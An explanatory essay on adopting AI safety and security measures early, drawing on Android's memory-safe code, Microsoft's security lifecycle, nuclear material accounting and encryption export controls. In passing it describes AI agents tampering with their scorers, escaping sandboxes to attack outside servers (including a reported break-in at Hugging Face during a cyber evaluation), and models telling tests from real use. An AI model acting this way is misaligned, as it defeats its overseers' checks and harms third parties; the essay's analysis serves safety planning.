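# Building safety and security into AI research from the start: what other dual-use fields can teach

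## What dual-use research is and what "from the start" means

Dual-use research is research whose results, tools or materials can be used for both good and serious harm. Familiar examples are chemistry, biological engineering, nuclear technology and cryptography. Over decades, people in these fields have developed ways to manage this risk. Some are informal, such as checking papers for dangerous content before publication, and others are laws, such as export controls. Aviation, where accidents have worried people at least as much as attacks, has developed its own practices.

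Artificial intelligence (AI) is also dual-use. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) gave the example of software that searches other software for weaknesses, which a system's owner can use to make repairs and an intruder can use to break in. They called AI dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is, and thought that researchers may be unable to avoid work that someone could use to cause harm. If so, a laboratory still has to work out which of its projects need special caution, and what kind, because the dual-use label alone doesn't distinguish between them.

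"Dual-use" also has a narrower meaning. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, trace it to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which in the 1990s applied the term to technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction and also have peaceful purposes. Specialists in arms control and export control still mostly use it to mean "civilian and military". The broad sense, "beneficial and harmful", fits AI research better because it covers misuse by non-military users, such as a criminal gang with a capable coding model.

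### Safety and security

Safety is protection against harm that nobody intends, including harm from a model acting outside its instructions. Security is protection against people or systems that try to steal, misuse or break something. Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) have one word for both, so people negotiating over nuclear risks had to specify which they meant.

The distinction changes how a team should measure risk. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that accidents tend to happen at a fairly stable rate, so engineers can estimate that rate from past data and try to reduce the expected harm. An attacker, however, looks for the worst case and repeats it. If a fault occurs by chance once in a million runs, a thousand test runs have about a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it, and that much testing may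 be enough for most uses where accidents are the only concern. But someone who controls the trigger can cause the fault every time.

Teams that think about either safety or security easily forget the other. In a 2023 technical report on a large language model, Qi and colleagues found 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security", and none of those five referred to attacks on the model. Similarly, American medical device manufacturers already worked under a risk-management framework for safety, yet the Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance on cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress legislated on it in 2022.

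Achieving both safety and security is difficult because a measure that serves one can damage the other. Secrecy is the clearest example. A laboratory that locks away its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with a copy can use to run the model) makes the model harder to steal. If it also locks away its training records and test results, it shuts out reviewers who might have noticed a dangerous flaw. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) accept that companies sometimes have to withhold details to protect trade secrets, but add that the resulting lack of transparency makes it harder for independent researchers to study the models.

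Openness for the sake of safety can weaken security. An engineer who describes an accident in full helps colleagues elsewhere avoid it, but may also show an attacker where a system is vulnerable. American officials faced this problem when they considered helping other countries with nuclear risks. They could often share safety techniques, but sharing security techniques might have exposed weaknesses in their own systems.

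AI also makes safety and security harder to separate, a problem older fields seldom had. Suppose a model with access to tools leaves its test environment and attacks a stranger's server. This is a safety failure for the laboratory running the model, because nobody there intended it, but the server's owner faces an attack like any other, and defences built for accidental faults will not stop it.

### The stages of a project

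An AI project passes through recognisable stages, although they overlap and teams often return to earlier ones. The table follows one project from the first idea to release.

| Stage | What the team does | What becomes costly to reverse afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Picks a capability to aim for and asks for staff and computers | The choice of capability: people, budgets and promises now rest on it |
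| Data | Collects, cleans and filters text, code and other examples | What the model will learn from: filtering is cheap before training, and a later change of mind means training again |
| Pretraining | Trains a general "base model" on very large amounts of data | The data and the design of the model: changing either means paying for the run again |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | Lets the model try tasks and adjusts it towards behaviour that scores well | The habits that the scoring rewarded, and any effect the model had on outside systems while practising |
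| Testing | Measures abilities and looks for failures | The secrecy of the tests: once the questions get into training data, the scores mean little |
| Internal use | Gives the model real work inside the company | Access rights, and the code and routines that staff have built around the model |
| Release | Sells access to the model as a service, or publishes the weights | With a service, customers' reliance on it; with published weights, everything |

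Pretraining is the most expensive step. Bengio and colleagues estimate that it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that acquiring the resources to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A team that discovers dangerous material in its data after such a run can pay for another one or try to mask the problem with further training, and neither option is attractive. Reinforcement learning and other later training usually need less computing power, so a laboratory can more easily afford to discard a bad result.

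However, the financial cost of a step is a poor guide to how hard it is to reverse, as the last column shows. Publishing weights costs almost nothing, but it is the hardest step in the table to reverse. Nobody can recall the copies, users can remove the safeguards more easily than they could from a hosted service, and they can run the model where the developer can't monitor it. Internal use tends to become irreversible gradually, as one team after another gives the model permission to do a task and then stops doing that task by hand.

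"From the start" therefore means before the work that a safeguard protects begins, which may be later than the project's first day. A safeguard the team chooses by then is an early measure, and one added after the system or research environment exists is a retrofit. The same safeguard can be either, depending on when the team chooses it. A rule about which websites a model may reach is early if the team settles it before RL starts, even if pretraining finished months earlier. It is a retrofit if the team writes it after the model has spent a week on the open internet.

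A reasonable argument against deciding everything early is that the team knows least about what its model will be able to do at the idea stage, and new capabilities sometimes appear without warning. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench ineffective measures if they act too soon or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. A research director faces the same dilemma on a smaller scale. One option is to set out at the start the points at which the team must stop and decide, but leave open the answers that depend on what the model turns out to do. This works only if someone has the authority to make the team stop.

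### Where the proposal comes from

Parts of the suggestion that AI researchers should borrow from older dual-use fields have a long history. The best-known version is the 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues, which grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counted 26 authors from 14 institutions. Several worked at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, so the proposal came partly from people who were building the technology.

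They made four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent malicious uses. Researchers and engineers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence what they choose to study, and contact the people concerned when they can foresee a harmful application. The field should identify best practices in areas with more mature methods for handling dual-use concerns, such as computer security, and adopt them where they apply. More kinds of people should take part in the discussion, including civil society, national security experts, businesses and the general public.

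The third recommendation matters most here. Workshop participants thought red teaming, in which experts attack their own organisation's systems to find weak points before somebody else does, was clearly worth importing. They were much less sure about formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as intended, because modern AI systems are so complex. Both practices come from computer security, so a practice from a mature field may still not suit AI.

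Brundage and colleagues also warned that regulators might by default try to control AI as governments had tried to control cryptography, through export rules, which had worked poorly. AI resembles cryptography in that it runs on general-purpose hardware, consists of algorithms rather than objects, and protects as well as harms. Brundage and colleagues thought such controls were a path "we should avoid, or at least take very cautiously". They drew encouragement from two meetings at which leading researchers had faced the risks of their own work, the 1968 Garmisch conference on unreliable software and the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA.

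The 2018 report presented its ideas as subjects for investigation and offered no evidence that borrowed practices would make AI research safer. It covered only deliberate misuse, with technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, and intentionally left out accidents and the pressure that competitors put on one another to cut corners. In the terms used above, the report is about security. Extending its advice to safety, and so to the methods of aviation or nuclear power, is a reasonable next step but needs separate arguments.

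Uptake has been patchy. In *Preparing for malicious uses of AI*, its statement on the report, OpenAI agreed that the field should get better at evaluating research projects for "perversion by malicious actors". Seven years later, Boulanin and colleagues were still recommending that industry bodies help to transfer lessons from safety-critical fields. Small and medium-sized firms commonly told them that they seldom put dual-use questions first and that large developers were much better equipped to handle such questions. These are impressions from meetings, not survey results, though firms have little reason to understate their own efforts.

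By 2026 the question had become urgent because models could cause harm during development without anyone misusing them, a risk that the 2018 paper had set aside. Most of the paper's scenarios begin with a person who obtains a working system and uses it against someone else, and safeguards against that can focus on publication and access. RL for agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, using tools) creates danger earlier, because every practice attempt is a real action on a real computer, taken by a model that nobody has finished testing. If an unwanted trick raises the score, training also makes it more frequent. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently, but reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes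 in evaluations. A safeguard that begins at release would have come too late to prevent what happened in July 2026, when agents in one of OpenAI's own cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### A project to work through

A hypothetical laboratory has a pretrained model that writes decent code, and its research lead wants to turn it into a coding agent by reinforcement learning on 1,000 tasks. Nine hundred are ordinary programming jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. The other 100 are security tasks, in which the agent receives a program with a hidden flaw and has to find the flaw, show that it is real and repair it. Each attempt runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where the agent has a command line, a file editor and a tool for installing software packages. An automatic scorer marks every attempt, and training makes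 the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

The research lead chooses the tasks and writes the plan. The head of research controls the computing budget and so decides whether the run begins. An infrastructure engineer builds the sandboxes. The company's security team, which looks after the office network and the stored weights, has not yet seen the plan, and nobody outside the laboratory has a say in it.

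If the research succeeds, the most obvious danger is that an agent that can find and demonstrate flaws in order to repair them can also find them for an attacker, whether that attacker is a paying customer or has stolen the weights. The 100 tasks are also a hazard because, together with their solutions, they are a small collection of working attacks.

Other things could go wrong long before there is a product. The package tool needs some connection to the outside world, and during training the agent might discover that this connection reaches further than the engineer thought. The agent might also learn to alter the scorer instead of solving the task, and training would then reinforce the tampering. Both could happen without anyone intending harm, and as easily on the ordinary tasks as on the security tasks.

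Much is still undecided. The research lead has not settled whether the agent needs all 100 security tasks, or whether it could learn to repair flaws without demonstrating attacks. The engineer does not know whether the sandboxes will have live internet access or a local copy of the packages. Nobody has said which test result would rule out using the agent on the company's own codebase, whether customers will get a service or downloadable weights, or whether the task set will be published with the research paper. It is also unclear who may stop the run if something odd shows up in the logs overnight.

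## Whether early measures cost less and work better

Early measures should cost less, because a team can change a plan more easily than a finished system on which other people rely. They may also prevent harm that a late measure would miss. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes this argument for AI. Where a technology spreads quickly and one failure sets off others, an early intervention based on limited information may prevent the harm, while a later, better-informed one may no longer work. Boulanin and colleagues think developers could prevent or reduce most of the risks civilian AI poses to international peace if they systematically looked for the dangers in their own work and acted on them.

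The standard objection comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. In *The social control of technology* (1980), he argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its life, when people can still change it. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is often too deeply embedded in the economy and society for anyone to control it easily. He called this the dilemma of control.

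Control becomes harder partly for political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that groups with an interest in a technology's survival form around it and obstruct attempts to restrain it. Laboratory teams that have come to rely on a coding agent likewise have a reason to resist changes to its permissions.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. He advised preferring decisions that people can correct cheaply when they turn out to be wrong, and he did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma.

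The dilemma matters more to a project when the cost of making changes rises steeply over time. If that cost rises a hundredfold, a team should act on even faint suspicions, but if it hardly rises, waiting is often sensible.

### The hundredfold claim

Software engineers have long said that a late fix costs up to 100 times as much as an early one. The claim goes back to Barry Boehm, an American software engineer who published a version of it in 1976 and the best-known version in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. Boehm plotted the relative cost of a fix against the stage of the project, using data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. The cost rose about a hundredfold on large projects before the software reached the customer, but rose less steeply on small ones.

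The reasoning is plausible, since one wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code and the tests and manuals that go with it. But in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues looked for the evidence and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. They identified only nine sources that used real project data, including the four in the book. They also examined a later paper's list of nine supposed studies of rising repair costs. Four were invented examples, one was a pen-and-paper exercise, and only Boehm's used data from real projects.

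The other evidence was mixed. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported that on large projects, fixing a fault after delivery cost well over 100 times as much as fixing it early, but they gave no raw data. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical faults took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours to fix late in a project.

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. All of them used the Team Software Process, in which developers time their own work and log each defect, including the stages at which it arose and was removed. The researchers calculated the time per fix by dividing the total time a team spent on an inspection or test by the number of defects it removed there. Slow tests therefore made late fixes appear to take longer, which should have favoured Boehm's claim.

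| Where the mistake arose | Median time to fix at the earliest check | Median time to fix at the latest check |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 minutes (design inspection) | 11 minutes (system test) |
| Planning | 8 minutes (requirements review) | 24 minutes (unit test) |
| Requirements | 13 minutes (requirements review) | 24 minutes (system test) |
| Design | 11 minutes (design review) | 14 minutes (acceptance test) |
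| Code | 10 minutes (code review) | 16 minutes (acceptance test) |

Only the threefold rise for planning mistakes was statistically significant. Menzies and colleagues also looked at the 90th percentile, where unusually long times should show up. The largest increase there was also threefold, from 42 to 126 minutes for mistakes in requirements.

This is good evidence against a hundredfold rise as a general law. It is weaker evidence against a twofold or threefold rise, because repair times varied so much that a difference of that size could easily fail a significance test. The projects were also small. Half had teams of six or fewer and lasted 61 days or less. The data stop at delivery and don't account for how serious a fault was. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed the method. Menzies and colleagues accept that delay may still be expensive in complex or safety-critical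 systems. For example, an aircraft carrier's basic design may be too expensive to change even if engineers can easily revise the software for its radar displays.

An AI laboratory does both kinds of work. The code for a sandbox or a scorer resembles the code in these projects, and fixing a bug in week six may take little longer than fixing it in week one. Training data are more like the carrier's basic design, because changing them can mean paying for pretraining again. Data filtering is therefore a strong candidate for an early measure.

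The study also measured only the repair, not the harm done before it. If a gap in a sandbox lets an agent attack a stranger's server, an engineer may be able to close the gap in ten minutes, but that won't undo the attack.

### Android's new code

Better evidence for prevention comes from Android, Google's operating system for phones. Much of Android is written in C and C++, programming languages in which programmers must manage memory themselves. A mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not, and attackers use these mistakes to take over devices. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust and Kotlin, prevent most of them.

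Around 2019 the Android team began to prioritise memory-safe languages for new code. According to Google (2024), memory errors accounted for 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 per cent in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts the share for 2025 below 20 per cent. The number of these vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall only because other kinds of flaw became more common.

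The team achieved this without rewriting the old code, most of which was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Changing only the new code was enough because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently modified code. As code ages, people find and fix its flaws, so the number remaining falls roughly exponentially. If a flaw survives for λ years on average, code that is t years old has e^(−t/λ) times as many flaws per line as new code. In Google's simulation λ is 2.5 years, so five-year-old code has e^(−2), or about a seventh, as many flaws per line as new code. The longer lifetimes found in a large study of open-source software give a little under a third.

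A team that stops adding new flaws ends up with fewer as the old ones disappear. Google simulated a codebase that doubles in size every six years and moves new work to safe languages over ten years. By the end of the simulation, vulnerabilities had dropped sharply, even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing.

Android was more than ten years old when this began, but choosing the language for each new component was still an early measure. Likewise, a laboratory that took no early measures at the start of one project can take them in its next piece of work. But old flaws may not fade in AI models as they do in Android, where many people look for them and can repair them one at a time. Unwanted behavior in a trained model may remain until somebody trains it out.

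Before 2019 Google relied on measures that came later in the process. Engineers patched flaws as they were found, added defences that made flaws harder to exploit and used automated tests to look for more. These measures helped, but their costs recurred and programmers kept introducing new memory errors.

Prevention also seems to have saved time. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size, written by overlapping groups of Google developers. The Rust changes needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions and spent about 25 per cent less time in review. Developers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. The comparison was observational, and work on C++ may be harder for reasons unrelated to the language, such as the age of the surrounding code. It also doesn't cover what Google spent on training its engineers and making the languages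 work together.

Vander Stoep's most striking figure is a thousandfold drop in the density of memory errors. It rests on a single flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines in C and C++. Developers caught that flaw before public release, and one of Android's older defences would have stopped attackers from exploiting it, so Google still has reason to keep those defences. All these figures except the open-source lifetimes come from Google's own data, but the decline has continued for six years and has a clear mechanism.

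### Microsoft's late start

Microsoft started its security work late and only afterwards moved it to the beginning of projects. In January 2002 Bill Gates, then its chairman, challenged employees to make the company's products more trustworthy. Microsoft told its Windows engineers to stop developing new features, and they instead took courses in secure programming, worked out how an attacker might approach each component and searched the existing code for flaws.

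Microsoft expected this "stand-down" to last 30 days. It took nearly two months and cost at least $100 million, as Abreu (2002) reported in *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln*. Most of the cost came from having 8,500 engineers stop coding, according to Fisher (2002) in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*. Microsoft (2003) later put the figures higher, at more than 11,000 engineers and ten weeks. By February 2003 the wider security programme had cost $200 million.

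The stand-down was largely a retrofit for Windows Server 2003. Redmond Channel Partner's *Managing Expectations on Trustworthy Computing* (2003) noted that it came two years into development, when some customers were already running a test version. The team met Collingridge's problem on a small scale. It wanted to remove certain old features, but customers depended on them, so it switched them off by default instead. It did remove a tool for discovering devices on a network, because a server does not need one.

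Microsoft then turned the emergency work into a routine, the Security Development Lifecycle, which its senior managers authorised in about 2004, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe the procedure:

1. While a product team is settling its requirements, a central security group assigns it an adviser, who stays until release and tells the team which security conditions the product will have to meet.
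2. During design, the team builds a threat model. For each component it lists what needs protection, how an attacker could reach it and what would prevent the attack. The team also keeps a record of the features exposed to attack and switches off those that most customers do not need.
3. While writing the code, developers avoid constructions known to be dangerous and review the code for security flaws. They also run tools that scan for flaws or feed the program malformed input.
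4. Once the product works and outside users are trying it, the team carries out a "security push", a concentrated review that includes old code.
5. Two to six months before completion, the central group reviews the software independently and reports on whether it is ready for customers.
6. After release, staff investigate the flaws that outsiders report and change their tools or reviews to catch similar ones.

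Microsoft's security staff considered threat modelling the most valuable part. By the company's count, it accounted for half of the bugs that engineers identified in the 2002 push. The staff did not believe that penetration testing, in which experts attack nearly finished software, could make a product secure. If such a test found many flaws, they wanted the team to repeat the earlier steps as well as fix the flaws.

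Microsoft issued fewer security bulletins, its notices of flaws and their fixes, for Windows Server 2003 than for Windows 2000 Server. In one count by Microsoft, Windows 2000 Server had 40 critical or important bulletins in its first 320 days on the market, and Windows Server 2003 had nine in its first 320 days. *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005) gives the company's totals as 62 and 24 but doesn't state the period, so the two counts can't be reliably combined.

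These drops are large, but the company that made the software did the counting, and the comparison covers only two products. The number of bulletins also depends on how hard outsiders look for flaws. Lipner and Howard thought it was too early to make conclusive claims.

Microsoft did not compare early measures with late ones either. It compared Windows 2000, which had no such process, with Windows Server 2003, which had most of it, some added in a rush near the end. Lipner and Howard also reported improvements in SQL Server and Exchange Server after security pushes that took place when both products were already on sale, so retrofitting can evidently work. The argument for starting earlier is that the 2002 push squeezed into a few weeks work that teams should have spread over a whole project, which disrupted their schedules and made the push depend heavily on support from top management.

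It is hard to say whether the stand-down paid for itself. *What security push?*, a blog post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, repeats a Microsoft employee's remark that responding to a major flaw often cost close to $1 million, but does not vouch for it. At that price, Microsoft would have had to avoid about 100 such responses to recover $100 million through its own savings. This calculation leaves out the losses of customers whose machines attackers would have broken into.

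### A rule for deciding

A team can weigh these considerations by making five estimates, with every cost in the same unit, here a week of the team's time.

- E is the cost of the early measure.
- p is the chance that the project will need a measure of this kind.
- q is the chance that the early measure proves to be the wrong one, so that the team has to retrofit anyway.
- R is the cost of the retrofit, including any interruption to the work. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in.
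- L is the harm that would happen before the retrofit was ready and that the right early measure would have prevented.

If the team waits, its expected loss is p × (R + L). If it acts early, it pays E for certain, and it still loses R + L when it needs a measure and has chosen the wrong one, which adds p × q × (R + L). Acting early is therefore the better choice when

E < (1 − q) × p × (R + L)

In the example of the coding agent and its package tool, the infrastructure engineer might need three weeks to build a local copy of the software packages, so that the sandboxes need no live internet connection. If the team started with a live connection and later had to cut it, stopping the run, rebuilding the sandboxes and repeating the training might take ten weeks. If harm is left out (L = 0) and the local copy is sure to be the right remedy, the copy is worth building when 3 < 10p, which means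 when the chance of needing it is above 0.3. If a late fix really took 100 times as long as an early one, R would be 300 weeks and a chance above 0.01 would be enough.

If there is a 40 per cent chance that the copy is the wrong measure, perhaps because the agent turns out to need packages that nobody thought to include, then q is 0.4. In that case 3 must be less than 6p, so the chance of needing the measure must exceed 0.5. Collingridge's objection bears on q, since a team that knows little about the danger is more likely to choose the wrong measure.

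Harm changes the result much more. The next table gives the chance of needing the measure above which the team should act early.

| Harm before the retrofit (L) | Remedy certain to be right (q = 0) | 40 per cent chance that it is wrong (q = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% |
| Equivalent to 20 weeks | 10% | 17% |
| Equivalent to 90 weeks | 3% | 5% |

Measuring the harm from an attack on a stranger's server in weeks of work requires a moral judgement as well as an estimate. Most of the harm may fall on the server's owner, so a laboratory that counts only its own losses will set L too low and wait too long to adopt safety measures.

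Even when L is very large, a precaution is justified only if it is likely to work. Suppose the harm is equivalent to 1,000 weeks and the chance of needing the measure is 1 per cent. With q at 0.4, three weeks of early work save about six weeks on average. With q at 0.9, they save only about one, and the team would do better to spend the time on a different safeguard.

Sometimes a small, reversible measure is better than a large early one. The engineer could spend half a week routing all the package tool's traffic through a single gateway that staff can tighten or close. This would not settle which sites the agent may reach. But suppose it cuts a later retrofit from ten weeks to four, whichever remedy the team eventually chooses. If p is 0.5 and L is zero, the gateway saves three weeks on average, a net gain of two and a half weeks. The local copy, with q at 0.4, also saves three weeks on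 average but takes three weeks of work, so it yields no net gain.

The gateway works less well if serious harm could occur before anyone closes it. If the gateway prevents none of that harm, the local copy is the better choice once L exceeds about eight weeks. An agent that attacked a stranger's server overnight could easily do more damage than that.

All these inputs are guesses, and p and q are usually the weakest, but a team can improve them with a small trial. The engineer could build the gateway first, then run a few of the ordinary programming tasks with the outside connection closed and record which packages the agent requests. If the trial lowered q from 0.4 to 0.1, the chance needed to justify the local copy would fall from 50 to about 33 per cent, even if the calculation left out harm. The team could still build the copy before the full run begins.

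## How to judge whether a practice transfers to AI

A practice that works well in its own field can still be wrong for AI. This risk is part of q in the rule for deciding when to act. A team can lower q by working out why the practice works in its own field and checking whether the same reason holds in an AI laboratory. Six questions help with this check.

1. Is there a scarce physical input that someone can count? If there is, an authority can control the work by controlling the input.
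2. Can people copy the dangerous thing at no cost? If they can, a single leak may supply everybody.
3. Do engineers understand how the thing fails well enough to calculate the risk? If they don't, a numerical safety target is only a guess.
4. Is there an intelligent adversary, and can the system itself act as one? Defences against chance faults assume that nobody is looking for the gaps.
5. Who does the work: states, companies or universities? The answer determines who can give orders and who loses money by obeying them.
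6. How fast does the field change? A standard that takes five years to negotiate may suit a reactor that runs for forty.

The table gives rough answers for six fields. They are judgements about each field as a whole, and specialists would dispute some of them.

| Field | Countable scarce input? | Free to copy? | Can engineers calculate failure? | Adversary? | Who does the work? | Pace of change |
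|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes: enriched uranium and plutonium | Material no, designs yes | Mostly, except for human error | Thieves and hostile states | States and licensed companies | Decades |
| Pathogen research | Partly: staff can list samples, but samples grow | Genetic sequences yes, live organisms cheaply with skill | Partly for known organisms, poorly for altered ones | Occasionally; organisms evolve but do not plan | Universities, state laboratories, companies | Years |
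| Chemicals | Partly: some ingredients are rare, many are ordinary goods | Material no, recipes yes | Mostly | Occasionally | Mainly companies | Years to decades |
| Aviation | Yes: aircraft and certified parts | No | Mostly, from long records | Rarely, as with hijackers | A few manufacturers, many airlines | Decades |
| Computer security | No | Yes | Seldom | Always | Companies, volunteers, states, criminals | Days to months |
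| AI | Partly: advanced chips | Weights and algorithms yes | Seldom | Yes, and the model can act as one | Mainly companies | Months |

No other field matches AI on every question. AI resembles computer security in most respects, but it also depends on chips, which an authority can count. AI is also the only field here where the thing being studied can look for a way around the safeguard.

AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) matches each feature of AI risk to a different field. It recommends cybersecurity for dealing with adversaries, finance for fast-moving risks, and environmental assessment for harm that falls on outsiders. Its advice against looking to slow-changing industries such as nuclear power is too sweeping. For example, the American "two-person" rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon, doesn't depend on how often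 weapon designs change. It depends on important actions being few enough for a second person to examine each one. An AI laboratory could apply the rule to a request to give an agent internet access, but not to every command the agent types.

A difference between two fields therefore matters only if the practice relies on the thing that differs.

### Counting plutonium and counting chips

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses nuclear safeguards to look for signs that a state is diverting civilian material to weapons. These safeguards depend on material accounting, in which an operator measures the material at the start of a period, records what enters and leaves, and measures again at the end.

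missing = (opening stock + arrivals) − (departures + closing stock)

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If it finds 108 kg, 2 kg is missing. The IAEA treats 8 kg as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. Inspectors check the records, take their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor the plant between visits.

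Even for nuclear material, accounting has limits. A large plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accounting also covers only material that inspectors know about. Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were checking the material it had declared.

Computing hardware is the nearest equivalent in AI to nuclear material. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips offer a point of control because they are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain (described in Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). Chips are in one respect easier to count than plutonium, because they come in whole units and can carry serial numbers. The stocktaking equation works for them unchanged.

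An inspector can know where the chips are without knowing what they are being used for. Chips are not used up, so a developer can make up for having fewer by running them for longer. Ninety days on 10,000 chips provides as much computing as 360 days on 2,500, if the smaller group works equally efficiently. An inspector would therefore have to count chip-hours, which requires seeing what happens inside the data centre. The threshold would also have to fall as algorithms improve, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall nearly as fast. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a run that took 10,000 chips would take 1,250 for a run of the same length three years later.

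Hidden chips are also harder to find because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, they are not radioactive.

Accounting cannot detect the copying of weights or algorithms. It detects theft by finding that something is missing, but a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the stock is complete and the equation gives zero.

Hatz finds widespread doubt in the literature about how much verification is possible, but also reports an argument by Baker that the problem could shrink to a size nuclear inspectors have handled before, if negotiators concentrate on chips and engineers develop the methods in time. An older negotiation shows why access would be the main obstacle to agreement. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the difference between the American and Soviet positions on a complete nuclear test ban could be expressed as the number of inspections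 a year each side would accept on its own soil. They never agreed on a number, and that summer they signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes at a distance. Training runs pose the same difficulty, since outsiders may be able to see a data centre and its power supply without learning what it is computing.

Inside a laboratory, access is less of a problem. Suppose the coding-agent project books 256 chips for 20 days, which is 122,880 chip-hours, and the machines' own counters show 126,000. If the two records normally agree to within 1 per cent, a gap of 2.5 per cent should be explained. A job may have crashed and restarted, or an agent may have used the cluster for something nobody asked for. The agent must not be able to alter the counters.

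The same check is much weaker in a very large run, which has the same problem as the plutonium plant. With 100,000 chips running for 90 days, an error of 1 per cent is 2.16 million chip-hours, enough to repeat the whole coding-agent run 17 times.

### Export controls on encryption

In the early 1990s, American law classed strong encryption software as a munition. The government wanted to keep it from foreign states and criminals whose messages its intelligence agencies hoped to read. A company needed a licence to sell encryption software abroad, and in practice could get one easily only if the product's keys were no longer than 40 bits.

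A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, which is few enough to try them all. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about eight days, using some 120 workstations and a few larger machines. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many values, so the same machines could not have tried them all in any practical amount of time. Companies such as Netscape, which made a popular web browser, produced a version of their software with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everybody else.

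Strong encryption software spread abroad despite US export rules. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters published the program's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it and turned it back into software. Foreign programmers also wrote their own encryption software. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

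The government moved commercial encryption to a less strict export list in 1996, and in January 2000 it allowed companies to export most products with keys of any length after a review.

Because of the controls, large companies shipped weak encryption abroad for most of the decade, and few ordinary customers replaced it. But the people with the most to hide could get strong encryption for free, so the rules mainly restricted people who followed them. The rules also created a lasting security risk. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could make modern browsers use the old export-grade settings, which many web servers still accepted.

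The test explains most of this outcome. Encryption software needed no scarce input and cost nothing to copy, and competent programmers in many countries could write it. AI algorithms are similar, and so are published model weights, except that running a large model takes substantial hardware.

A control on unpublished model weights could delay their spread, although one theft might end the delay. A volunteer with a textbook could write an encryption program, but only a few companies can train a leading model, and each has a commercial reason to guard it. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department wrote a rule that exempted published weights but would have required licences to export those of the most capable closed models. The department announced in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it was withdrawing the rule, so there is no record of how well it would have worked.

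### The dispute over nuclear comparisons

People who run AI companies and people who want to regulate those companies often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that most accept large differences between the two. She concludes that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, and describes three ways it can help.

The comparison with nuclear weapons can supply concepts for thinking about AI. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, for instance, describes rivalry between AI developers as a game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The comparison can also supply warnings. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused because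 it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead, and AI proposals that lock in one country's advantage may meet the same response. Finally, because governments seriously discussed such a plan, it is easier to discuss equally ambitious ones now.

This argument is convincing, but it applies more to ideas than to procedures. A metaphor or warning can be useful even if AI has little in common with nuclear technology, whereas a procedure works only if AI shares the conditions it depends on. Hatz accepts that direct transfer requires more similarity. Her method also favours her conclusion, because she included only works that engaged with the nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, and people who thought the comparison useless had less reason to write such works. Her review shows how writers have used nuclear history, but not whether measures based on it would reduce harm.

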